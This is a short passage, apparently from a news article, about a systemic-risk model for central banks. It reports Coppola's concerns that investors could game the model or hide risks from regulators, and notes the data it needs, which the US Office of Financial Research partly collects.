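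Investors would also react to the model. They might buy assets it marks as vulnerable, expecting regulators to rescue them, or move their risks to a corner that Coppola calls "more invisible to the regulator". Coppola says the approach needs much more research before central banks use it. It also needs detailed data on who holds what. In the United States, collecting that data is partly the job of the Office of Financial Research and its much smaller staff.
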